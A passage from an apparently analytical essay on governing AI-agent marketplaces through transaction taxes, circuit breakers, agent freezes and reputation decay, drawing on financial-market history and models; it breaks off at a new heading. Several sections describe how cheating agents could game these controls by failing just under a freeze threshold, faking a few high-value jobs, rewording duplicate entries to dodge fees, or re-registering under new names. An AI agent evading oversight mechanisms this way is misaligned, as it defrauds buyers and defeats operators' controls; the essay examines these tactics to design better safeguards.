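Traders can bundle several small trades into one contract, which keeps the trades on the platform but reduces the tax they pay. Suppose a buyer has ten small translation jobs, each with a gain of $2. A charge of $3 per trade stops all ten if they are traded separately, but a single contract for all of them has a gain of $20, well above the charge. Bundling therefore rescues some good trades, but the buyer has to accept or reject the ten jobs as one delivery, and cheats can bundle too.

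Britain's stamp duty is a tax on registering the transfer of a share from one owner to another. Campbell and Froot describe how investors could avoid registering a transfer by buying shares and reselling them within the same two-week settlement period. The government closed that loophole in 1986. Customers of the same nominee, a firm that holds shares in its own name for others, could also trade among themselves without a registered transfer. The tax authorities responded by charging a triple rate on shares going into the accounts of nominees that offered this service. An agent marketplace might see similar avoidance if one registered agent acted for a hundred others and settled their trades internally.

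British stamp duty has worked far better than the Swedish tax. The American institutions that escaped most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full 0.5% in Britain, and the duty on British shares raised £830 million in the 1992–93 fiscal year. Buyers can use a foreign broker, but they still have to pay the duty to register as the legal owner of a British share. An agent marketplace could similarly charge for something that only it can supply, such as an entry in a seller's reputation record.

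Agents trade less when they can't avoid a charge. Campbell and Froot cite estimates that a 10% rise in the cost of trading reduces turnover by 10 to 17% in the long run. Stamp duty was about half the total cost of trading British shares, and by those estimates it had cut turnover to less than half of what it might have been. Preventing avoidance therefore protects revenue, but some of the trade that would have moved elsewhere doesn't happen at all.

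### How the market matches traders

The effect of a flat charge also depends on how buyers find sellers. Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009), in *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, simulated the same kind of traders in two types of market. In a double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell, and the computer matches them. In a dealer market, one dealer is always ready to trade at its posted prices. The traders acted on a mix of trends, guesses about the true value, and chance, and they tended to stop trading for a while after it had been unprofitable. Each experiment had 100 runs of 5,000 trading days, with different levels of tax.

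With 1,000 traders, a tax of roughly 0.1% of the price reduced trading by similar amounts in the dealer market and the double auction. The typical daily price movement fell by about 0.10 percentage points in the dealer market, from an average of around 1.2%, but by only 0.02 percentage points in the double auction. The traders who dropped out tended to be those whose offers had been closest to the going price. In the auction, their departure left gaps between the remaining offers, so a single order could move the price a long way, which cancelled most of the calming effect. In the dealer market, the dealer filled the gaps. The tax did not reliably bring prices closer to the true value in either market.

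The idealised dealer in Pellizzari and Westerhoff's model keeps its spread fixed and never withdraws, whereas Canada's market makers widened their spreads as soon as the fee was introduced. The auction result is probably the better guide for a marketplace like NEAR's, where a requester posts a job and waits for bids. If a charge deters the most competitive bidders, every requester has fewer good offers to choose from. An operator that itself sold a standard service, such as spare computing time, at a posted price would be closer to the dealer case, provided it kept selling when demand surged.

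### Charges graded by harm

A graded tax is meant to tie the charge to the harm done. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for adding near-duplicate text to a shared database. Pellizzari and Westerhoff credit Spahn with the suggestion that the tax rate rise with price volatility, so that the charge is highest when speculation is likely to do the most damage.

*Non-Value-Added Tax to improve market fairness and quality* proposes taxing profits according to where they come from. If a trader's profit on a share is larger than the change in the share's underlying value, the excess must have come from following the crowd, and the trader pays tax on it. In a simulated market, this tax significantly reduced volatility and prevented bubbles and crashes. However, the simulation specifies the underlying value, which a real tax office would have to estimate. People in real markets trade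 partly because they disagree about that value.

How well does an operator need to measure harm before a graded tax is worth having? In the example market, suppose a detector flags a share *d* of the harmful trades and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, and each flagged trade pays $12. No trade has a gain that large, so every flagged trade stops. Stopping all the harmful trades would be worth $90 and stopping all the honest ones would cost $500, which gives

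welfare = 410 + 90*d* − 500*f*.

A detector that catches 80% of harmful trades and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones raises welfare to $432. If it wrongly flags 20%, welfare falls to $382, which is worse than having no tax. The detector breaks even when it flags harmful trades about 5.6 times as often as honest ones. If welfare excludes the cheats' gains, the formula becomes 260 + 240*d* − 500*f*, and a ratio of just over 2 is enough. The detector with 20% false alarms would then raise welfare from $260 to $352, so whether the operator should use it depends on whether the cheats' gains count as welfare, a question on which Becker and Stigler disagreed.

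Lowering the charge does not improve that detector's result much on Becker's measure. The detector would flag 16 harmful trades and 20 honest ones, with an average harm of $5.33 per trade. A charge of $5.33 on each would let most of the harmful trades continue, because they have larger gains than the honest ones, and welfare would be about $389.

Agents will also adapt to whatever the operator measures. A seller facing a fee on duplicate text can have a language model reword each entry until it looks new, which costs almost nothing and leaves the database just as cluttered. A charge at the time of the deal would have to be based on predicted losses, because the losses from a token scheme like *letssendit* on ClawHub would come after the agents had paid in.

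If an operator can recognise a trade whose harm exceeds any possible gain, it can block the trade, and a tax adds nothing. A tax graded by harm is more useful for smaller harms that vary from trade to trade and are sometimes worth causing, such as heavy use of shared computing at a busy hour. An agent with an urgent job can pay the tax and run it immediately, while one with a routine job waits until night. The operator can measure this harm from its own server logs.

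## Circuit breakers

A tax applies to every trade, whereas a circuit breaker does nothing until the market or an agent reaches a set limit. This makes it a natural choice for sudden problems, such as a cascade of wrong prices or an agent that has begun to cheat. Once triggered, however, it stops good trades along with bad ones.

The term "circuit breaker" has at least four meanings. It can refer to a market-wide halt or an agent freeze. In software, it is code that stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. Zou and colleagues also used the term in 2024 for a way of training neural networks. Only the halt and the freeze are rules about who may trade, so only they are tools for a marketplace operator.

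### The parts of a breaker

A breaker has five parts: a signal, a window over which the operator measures it, a threshold, a length of halt and a rule for resuming trading. In a simple example described in Misunderstood Finance (2010), US regulators introduced a rule in June 2010 that stopped trading in a single share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the preceding five minutes. The exchange also had to decide how trading would restart, for instance at any price or only within a band around the last one. This detail added to the trouble in August 2015.

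*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the three thresholds of the US market-wide circuit breaker. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

For an agent freeze, the signal might be failed deliveries and the window the agent's last ten trades. The operator has to choose all five parts beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people will often be too slow to step in during the trouble.

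### False alarms in an agent freeze

A freeze is a statistical test, and it makes both of the usual mistakes: it stops some honest agents and misses some cheats. Suppose an honest agent fails 10% of its trades by accident, through a broken tool or a misread request, while a cheat fails 40%. The operator sees the failures but not the reasons for them. If each trade fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* failures in *n* trades is

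P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* trades out of *n*.

A rule that freezes an agent at three failures in ten trades catches 83% of cheats and 7% of honest agents. The share of freezes that hit honest agents rises as cheats become rarer. In a marketplace with 95 honest agents and 5 cheats, the rule freezes about 6.7 honest agents and 4.2 cheats, so 62% of the freezes hit honest agents. If a fifth of the agents were cheats, the figure would be 25%.

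A longer test is much more accurate. Freezing agents that fail at least eight of 30 trades catches 96% of cheats and only 0.8% of honest agents, and the share of frozen agents that are honest drops to 13%. But a cheat makes about 12 bad trades before the test ends, compared with four under the shorter test.

The short test could run three times in the same 30 trades, so this comparison is a bit unfair. Run three times, it catches over 99% of cheats after about five bad trades each, and freezes 20% of honest agents. With 95 honest agents and 5 cheats, the operator would freeze 18 more honest agents than under the long test and prevent 36 more bad trades. The short test is better only if a bad trade does more than half as much damage as a wrongful freeze. That probably isn't true of small translation jobs, but it clearly is of a skill that steals passwords, where even waiting for three failures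 is too slow.

The operator can improve the long test by freezing an agent at its eighth failure, without waiting for the thirtieth trade. This freezes exactly the same agents, because the failure count can't fall, but it stops a cheat after eight bad trades instead of 12.

The binomial formula assumes that failures are independent and truthfully reported, but neither assumption is safe. An honest agent whose translation tool breaks may fail five jobs in a row. A rival might also buy two of an honest agent's ten jobs and falsely report both as failures. Under the short test, that raises the agent's chance of a freeze from 7% to 57%, because one real failure in the other eight jobs is enough to trigger it. Under the long test, two false reports raise the chance from 0.8% to about 5.5%.

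### How long a freeze should last

The next table adds the length of the freeze. It assumes that each agent makes ten trades a day, the operator checks at the end of each window, and the agent returns from a freeze with its record cleared.

| Test | Length of freeze | Bad trades per cheat per day | Trading days an honest agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.0 | 0% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 1 day | 2.2 | 7% |
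| 3 failures in 10 | 7 days | 0.6 | 33% |
| 8 failures in 30 | 7 days | 1.2 | 2% |
| 8 failures in 30 | 30 days | 0.4 | 7% |

With the short test and a one-day freeze, a cheating agent trades for 1.2 days on average, sits out a day and starts again, so the rule prevents less than half of its bad trades. The long test with a 30-day freeze harms honest agents about as much but leaves less than a fifth as many bad trades as the short test with a one-day freeze. On these numbers, an operator should use the long test and the 30-day freeze.

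That advice depends on the cheating agent coming back under the same name. If it can register again within a minute, the length of the freeze hardly matters, and the slower test gives it more time to do damage under each new name.

The harm circuit breakers do to honest agents deserves as much attention as the share of bad agents they catch. Unlike a fine, which only transfers money, a wrongful freeze prevents useful work. It may also delay a longer job that needed the frozen agent for its next step.

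### The crash of May 2010

A freeze is little use against a cascade with no culprit, such as the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is quoted in Mother Jones (2010). It describes a computer program that was selling E-minis, a type of S&P 500 futures contract, for a single firm. According to the New York Times, also quoted in Mother Jones, the regulators blamed the firm's attempt to hedge and found no market manipulation.

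By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 of a planned 75,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. In the same few minutes, traders the report classes as fundamental sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Staff slides from SEC and CFTC (2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause.

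Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, explains that one such sale pushes the price down to the next trader's level, which triggers another sale. During the pause, new buying orders can arrive and match the waiting sales before they go through at absurd prices. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the pause, but far fewer orders were on offer than before. The pause seems to have stopped the fall without restoring the market's usual capacity.

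We can't be sure that the pause turned prices around, since they might have turned at 2:46 anyway. The explanation is still plausible because it requires only that buyers existed and were a few seconds late. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) gives a more general version. Traders sending orders into a very busy market don't know everything that should affect those orders, including what others are doing at that moment. When trading volume jumps, prices can therefore end up far from where informed traders would have put them, and a well-designed halt may give the information time to spread.

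In a run, traders sell only because they fear that there will be no buyers later. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) shows in a model that a suitably calibrated breaker can prevent a run by curbing excessive trading. The breaker is most restrictive when a run would do the most damage, so it depends on forecasts of how easily people will be able to trade.

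Some halts do not change where prices end up. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examined a small stock market during the worldwide crash of October 1987. Halts reduced the initial loss and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on the long-run response. If the bad news is real, this is roughly what a breaker should do.

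The five-second pause suggests that a halt in an agent marketplace should last about as long as agents need to reconsider. A language-model agent that has to gather fresh quotes and check its owner's budget might need a minute or two. A day-long halt would add little benefit unless a person has to repair something.

### The halts of August 2015

After 2010, US regulators moved towards circuit breakers for individual securities. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the "limit up-limit down" rule, which the agency approved in May 2012 to prevent trades after a large, sudden price move. The rule sets a moving band of permitted prices for each security and pauses trading in that security if its price stays at the edge of the band.

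The rule had a hard test on Monday, 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was already more than 5% below Friday's close before the market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day. Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, were especially prone to halts. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that price moves triggered pauses in 302 of 1,569 such funds (19.2%).

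InvestmentNews reports that rules meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares inside the funds. A fund is worth the sum of what it holds, so without those prices traders could only guess at its value. Many funds plunged, which tripped their own circuit breakers. The delays can't fully explain the turmoil, since a fund holding shares from the Nasdaq exchange also swung violently that morning.

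The rule for reopening after a halt made things worse. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports the SEC's finding that NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, let them reopen only within a narrow price band. A fund that had fallen far below its value could therefore recover only in small steps, and the bands may have caused further delays. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, adds that some halts came within a minute of a reopening. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), from a company that sells such funds, counts 773 halts while prices were rising and 505 while they were falling, so many of the halts interrupted a recovery.

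Something similar could happen with agent freezes. Suppose forty agents buy exchange rates from one data agent, and the operator freezes it after three bad deliveries. The forty buyers start to miss their own deadlines, and some of them reach three failures in ten. An operator can reduce this risk by not counting failures caused by another agent's freeze, but only if it knows which agents depend on each other.

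### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016, after share prices soared and crashed in 2015. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It hit the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58. Excluding the pause, the market was open for about 13 minutes that day.

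The regulator suspended the breaker that night. BOFIT (2016), a research unit of Finland's central bank, reports that the regulator admitted the breaker had amplified volatility. FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness* quotes the regulator as concluding that the negative effect was bigger than the positive one.

The design had an obvious flaw. Once the market reopened after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem with the older US breaker in October 1997. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the market reopening, the index reached the 550-point limit that ended the day's trading. Prices stabilised the next day, and regulators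 later set much wider limits.

Jian and colleagues note that no major economic news explains China's falls that week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. But the rule lasted four trading days and the market had already been fragile for months, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the breaker caused.

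### The rush before a halt

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, predicted that traders who fear a halt can help to cause it. Someone who has to sell a large holding would normally spread the sale over the day. If a halt looks likely, the trader sells early rather than risk being unable to sell at all. When many traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

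Subrahmanyam's model also covers a halt that applies to both a main market and a smaller one. Traders move from the main market to the smaller one, which becomes busier and more volatile, while the main market becomes less volatile but harder to trade in. An operator that looked only at the main market could wrongly conclude that the halt had worked.

Chen and colleagues explain the rush without assuming that anyone must sell by a certain time. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about a company's prospects, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. The optimists couldn't sell during a halt, and bad news might leave their shares worth less than their debts, so they have to pay off the loans before the halt begins. They sell to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. At the threshold, the price reflects the pessimists' opinion alone, even if they own very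 little of the market. The effect can be stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the price has further to fall from the majority's opinion to theirs.

The model implies that prices will reach a circuit breaker's limit more often once the breaker exists. If an operator sets the threshold at a level that past price moves rarely reached, data from before the breaker will therefore make a tight threshold look safer than it is.

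The 2017 draft concludes that a breaker reduces welfare by preventing investors from sharing risk. According to the summary of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can raise welfare if enough of the trading is irrational speculation. The published paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), also tests the theory's predictions, using trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, according to MIT Sloan's description. As the market approached the nearest threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the theory, but markets near a threshold have usually had bad news, which can have the same effects without a breaker.

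Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second trading in Chinese share-index futures before and during the four days the breaker was in force. They found that ordinary volatility did not increase as the price approached the 5% threshold, and the price was no more likely to fall further. Sudden jumps did become more likely, and most of the extra jumps were downward. In an earlier period with a similarly large fall but no breaker, distance from the 5% line made no difference. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, but the supply of offers did not.

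*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), however, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and found no rush to trade as the trigger approached. Trading and volatility slowed instead. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders also held back just before the four US market-wide halts in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members run circuit breakers, published that study, but Clapham's independent result is similar.

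The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement, since traders have more reason to get out before a halt if being caught in it would hurt them more. Missing a few minutes of trading in one European share is a nuisance, whereas Chinese investors faced losing the whole day's trading in every share. The market in Chen and colleagues' model also stays shut until the end of the period.

The studies also disagree about what happened after the US halts. *Circuit breakers and market quality* reports that, on average, returns stabilised and trading became cheaper. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that he had seen no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared those halts, and that it would probably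 have been fine without them. This disagreement may not be settled soon, as *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review published by the British government, warns that breakers trip too rarely for reliable tests.

AI agents might rush to trade before a halt more than people do. An agent can read the marketplace's rules and check every second how close the price is to the threshold. If the price of computing time has risen 45% since the morning and the operator halts trade at 50%, every agent with a job due tonight should buy now. A high threshold and a short halt would weaken this incentive. Chen also recommends monitoring direct evidence of disorder as well as price. On an agent marketplace, that evidence might be a surge in cancelled deals, or hundreds of agents repeating the same bid.

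### Stopping a trade before or after it happens

The US market-wide circuit breaker reacts to the prices of completed trades, while a price limit can block a trade before it happens. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016), a working paper for the French research institute OFCE, compared the two approaches in a simulated share market.

The simulated market has slow traders, who follow either trends or the share's underlying value, and fast traders, who become active when the price has moved enough. The simulation ran 50 times, each for 1,200 trading rounds that represent one minute each. A flash crash is a fall of at least 5% with a recovery within 30 minutes. Without any breaker, there were about 4.6 crashes per run, lasting 7.1 minutes on average. With only slow traders, there were none.

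In the first experiment, the market closed for five minutes after a price move of more than 5%. Crashes lasted 13.3 minutes, which was 6.2 minutes longer than without the halt. Fast traders cause the crashes in this model, but they also end them, because their new orders fill the gaps on both sides of the market. The halt kept them out when they were most useful. But the increase is not much longer than the halt, so a simpler explanation is that prices mostly stood still for five minutes and then recovered as before.

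In the second experiment, the market closed before any trade could take place outside the 5% limit, and flash crashes disappeared. This result is almost true by definition, because the simulation can't record a 5% fall if no trade can happen at a price 5% lower. The drop in volatility from 0.016 to 0.005 is somewhat more informative, though the limit also produces part of it mechanically. Jacob Leal and Napoletano call the later halt's effect on volatility negligible, but their table shows a fall from 0.016 to 0.010.

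The simulated traders respond to prices and expected profits but ignore how close the market is to a halt, so the model can't produce a rush to trade before one. Its result is therefore best read as a point about timing. Once the bad trades have happened, closing the market may only keep out the traders who would have corrected the price.

An operator could set price limits for standard goods. For example, it might reject any sale of computing time at more than 30% above the median price of the past hour, and ask the buying agent to confirm the price with its owner. Price limits are harder to set for custom work, such as a research report, because it has no going price. A limit on what one agent can spend in an hour would still work for custom work, since the operator can set it without estimating what the report is worth.

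### Conduct just inside a threshold

Agents can also exploit a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Under the rule of three failures in ten, a cheat with perfect control over its failures could fail two of every ten trades indefinitely without a freeze. An honest agent, whose failures come at random, has about a 52% chance of at least one freeze over 100 trades, so the rule would mainly punish bad luck.

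Real cheats also fail some jobs by accident, but they can wait until the end of a window to see whether they can commit another fraud without tripping the breaker. They can also choose which jobs to fail. An agent that does eight $5 translations properly and fakes two $500 code reviews has failed 20% of its jobs by number and 96% by value. Weighting failures by value would expose this agent, but an honest agent could then trip the breaker with a single accident on a large job.

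Longer windows leave less room for cheating, but the improvement is slow. If honest agents fail in 10% of trades, a breaker that trips at 18 failures in 100 trades would wrongly freeze about 1% of them, and a careful cheat could still fail 17% of the time without tripping it.

Price breakers have the same weakness. Under a rule that halts trading after a 10% move in five minutes, a price can rise 9% every five minutes and nearly triple in an hour. A second limit over a longer window, such as 30% in an hour, would stop this, and a marketplace can easily run both.

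The secret, changing triggers that Tomašev and colleagues favour would make such conduct harder. They should also make a rush less likely, since agents can't tell when a trigger is close. But an honest seller can't tell how close it is to a freeze either, and would find one harder to contest. A reasonable compromise may be to publish what the operator measures and what a frozen agent can do about a freeze, but keep the exact thresholds private.

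### Graded responses and delays

A circuit breaker can raise fees or impose a speed limit before it stops activity completely, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. For a single agent, the first step might be a cap on the size of its jobs.

Suppose a marketplace caps an agent at $10 per job after three failures in ten trades, and freezes it after another three in the next ten. Only 0.5% of honest agents would fail both tests, compared with 69% of cheats. The 30-trade test catches more cheats, 96%, but the cap limits the damage before the freeze. A cheat that fakes four $100 jobs before the cap and four $10 jobs after it costs its buyers $440, compared with $1,200 over 30 uncapped trades. The 7% of honest agents that fail the first test lose some business, but most recover by doing ten small jobs well.

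The 0.5% figure again holds only if failures are independent. An honest agent with a broken tool will probably fail the second test too, though this is less unfair because its work is bad until someone fixes the tool. Cheats can also learn the steps and behave well whenever they are under the cap.

In a market-wide cascade, a milder first step should weaken the motive to rush, because agents can still trade slowly. Rising fees are less helpful, because agents that know the fee will double at a certain price have a reason to trade just before the market reaches that price. A speed limit for everyone, such as one bid per agent per minute, seems safer to me than a surcharge, though an owner with a hundred agents could still make a hundred bids per minute.

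Delaying payment is gentler still. The operator lets the deal go ahead but holds the payment while the buyer inspects the work. Holding $1,000 for a day costs the seller about 27 cents at 10% annual interest, far less than most freezes would. A one-day hold on transfers to new wallets might also have exposed a scheme like *letssendit*, since the operator would have seen many agents paying the same unknown recipient.

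But delaying a payment helps only if someone discovers a problem before the delay ends. A buyer may not discover for months that its agent checked only 50 of 500 invoices. People reviewing held payments may also fall behind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, includes among the ways such systems fail oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. Delays also add up. If a job passes through ten agents and each waits a day for its payment before starting the next step, a task that needs an hour of computing takes more than a week.

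Impatient agents may respond to a circuit breaker's delay by dealing elsewhere. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared platforms, where several organisations accept common rules, from open environments with no central authority. An operator can hold a payment or call a halt on a shared platform, but nobody has that power in an open environment, so later breakers won't affect agents that a delay has driven there.

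## Reputation decay

A reputation score can cover an agent's whole history, whereas an agent freeze depends on its last few trades. A long history helps buyers who have never dealt with the agent, but it also lets the agent keep a good score after its work gets worse. An agent that did 1,000 jobs well can do the next 50 badly and still show a success rate above 95%. Decay limits this problem by making old trades count for less.

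### The retention factor

The retention factor, λ, is the share of a reputation score that the operator keeps from one period to the next. At λ = 1 nothing fades. After *n* periods a share λ^*n* of the old score remains, so the half-life, the time it takes for half of it to fade, is

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

The half-life is about 4.3 periods at λ = 0.85, 13.5 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99, so small changes in λ near 1 have a large effect. A period can be a day, a week or a single trade. The choice matters because 13.5 trades may take a translation agent an hour and an agent that reviews merger contracts a year.

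Some marketplaces instead use a window, showing only an agent's average rating over recent trades. Each trade counts in full until it drops out of the window. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) describe such mechanisms as widely used.

### Averages and running totals

Suppose a good trade scores 1 and a bad trade 0. In a plain average of 1,000 good ratings, one bad trade lowers the score by about 0.001. A moving average gives more weight to recent trades:

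new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest rating.

With λ = 0.9, a bad trade lowers a perfect score to 0.9, a fall a hundred times larger. The score also recovers quickly, because each good trade shrinks the gap by a tenth. After 22 good trades, the score is back within 0.01 of perfect.

A running total works differently:

new total = λ × old total + latest points.

Decay here erases bad marks as well as good ones. If an agent misses a point today, its total is lower by 1 now, by λ next period, by λ² the period after, and so on. Suppose the agent's owner values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, a discount factor of 0.95. The lost point then costs

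1 + 0.95λ + (0.95λ)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95λ).

At λ = 1, the penalty is equivalent to 20 periods with a total one point lower. At λ = 0.85, it is equivalent to about 5.2 such periods, so decay removes roughly three quarters of the penalty.

The same sum for a moving average is (1 − λ) / (1 − 0.95λ), which rises as λ falls. The table compares the two, assuming one trade per period. The last column gives the standard deviation of the average for an honest agent that accidentally fails 10% of its jobs.

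| λ | Half-life (trades) | Cost of a bad trade, moving average | Cost of a bad trade, running total | Random wobble in an honest agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 5.2 | 0.085 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.51 | 10.3 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.17 | 16.8 | 0.021 |
| 1 (no decay, 1,000 past trades) | none | 0.02 | 20 | 0.009 |

So faster decay strengthens the penalty in an average and weakens it in a running total, even though multiplying a running total by 1 − λ turns it into a moving average. The results differ because the table assumes that a point brings the agent the same money whatever λ is. In a running total, an agent that earns a point on every trade levels off at 20 points when λ = 0.95 and at 6.7 when λ = 0.85, so each point is a larger part of the total under faster decay. An operator that lowers λ in a running total should therefore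 raise the reward for each point to avoid weakening the penalty for cheating.

The last column shows the drawback of averaging over a short history. At λ = 0.85, an honest agent's score will often fall below 0.8 by chance.

### Why long records lose their force

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) gives a deeper reason to doubt lifetime scores. In its model, one seller deals with a long line of buyers. The buyers can't see the seller's effort, only an imperfect signal of it, such as whether a job failed. They also don't know whether the seller always works carefully or is an ordinary seller that does so only when it pays. The paper proves that an ordinary seller can't keep a reputation for careful work forever, unless it would have worked carefully even if buyers had known its type all along.

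Suppose careful agents fail 10% of jobs and cheats fail 40%, as in the earlier freeze example. Cheats are four times as likely to fail, so each failure divides the odds that an agent is careful by four. After one failure, a buyer who was 80% sure the agent was careful drops to 50%, while a buyer who was 99.9% sure drops only to 99.6%. An agent with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing by doing one job carelessly, or the next. Over time the lapses add up, and buyers learn whether the agent is careful.

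The proof depends on monitoring being imperfect. If buyers could see every lapse, a single one would expose the seller. Monitoring is nearly perfect for jobs whose output a computer can check completely, such as sorting a file, so an operator has less need for reputation decay there.

The result concerns the very long run and doesn't show how many trades it takes for a reputation to wear out. Cripps and colleagues accept earlier findings that a patient seller can benefit greatly from its reputation in the meantime. They conclude that a lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing buyers' doubts, for example sellers whose type can change. AI agents fit that description rather well, because an owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old record then describes software the agent no longer uses. If the agent hasn't changed, decay creates the doubt artificially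 by discarding evidence.

### Ratings that make agents work harder

That evidence has some value, so there is a trade-off between informing buyers and motivating sellers. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, work out which rating would make a worker try hardest. In their simplest example, a worker's output is the sum of effort, ability and luck. Nobody knows the ability at first, including the worker, and employers pay in advance for the output they expect. If ability never changes and employers see every past output, their best estimate gives each output equal weight, much like a plain average. The worker's effort in period *t* is then

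effort = Σ δ^*j* / (*t* + *j* − 1 + 1/*v*), summed over the remaining periods *j* = 1, 2, 3, …

where δ is the worker's discount factor and *v* is the initial uncertainty about ability, compared with the luck in one period's output. With δ = 0.95, *v* = 1 and a very long career, effort is about 2.2 in the first period and 0.16 in the 101st. The efficient level is 1. The newcomer works too hard and the veteran coasts, because one more result barely changes what employers think of a veteran.

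Hörner and Lambert show that the most motivating rating is the sum of the rater's best estimate of current ability and a term that discounts past performance at the worker's own discount rate. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, this second term would have a retention factor of about 0.95 and a half-life of 13.5 periods. An agent whose owner plans to shut it down next week would need a score that reacts almost immediately. In some cases, a good past result should count against the worker later, as when last year's sales become this year's target.

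The right speed of forgetting depends on how far ahead sellers look, which differs between agents and which an operator has to guess. Copying λ = 0.95 from this model into a marketplace would therefore be a mistake. The model also assumes that workers don't know their own ability, whereas the publisher of a malicious skill knows exactly what it is selling.

A different model makes the length of the record irrelevant. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, considers sellers who are all equally able and equally tempted to cheat after payment. Buyers rate each trade as good or bad, and the marketplace shows roughly how many of the last *N* ratings were bad. The greatest efficiency the marketplace can reach is the same for every *N*, so showing only the latest rating can work as well as showing the entire history. Buyers have nothing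 to learn about ability here, and the record serves only as a threat. (A bad rating stays longer in a longer record, but buyers can punish it less at any one time, which is probably why the length drops out.)

Some loss remains in this model no matter how many ratings are shown. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* relates the loss to the chance that an honest seller gets an unfair bad rating. If sellers can also change their names for free, the number of ratings shown does matter, and Dellarocas finds that showing only one is strictly best.

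I would expect most agent marketplaces to lie between these models, since their sellers differ in both ability and honesty.

### How often to update

An operator can also delay publishing ratings. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, compares a marketplace that publishes each rating immediately with one that waits for *k* trades and then publishes a summary of their ratings. Each new summary replaces the previous one, so old ratings drop out *k* trades at a time. Waiting can produce more honest trade if ratings are noisy and honest sellers earn a high enough margin.

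*Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas* (Smith School of Business) explains the trade-off in publishing ratings in batches. Mistaken ratings weaken deterrence by punishing honest sellers, and a batch averages out some of the mistakes. But a longer wait gives a fraudulent seller more time before anyone finds out. This delay may matter more for AI agents than it did on eBay, because an agent can complete a batch of ten jobs in a minute. Limiting each batch by time as well as by number of trades would help a little, since no summary would then be more than, say, an hour late.

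### What a good name was worth on eBay

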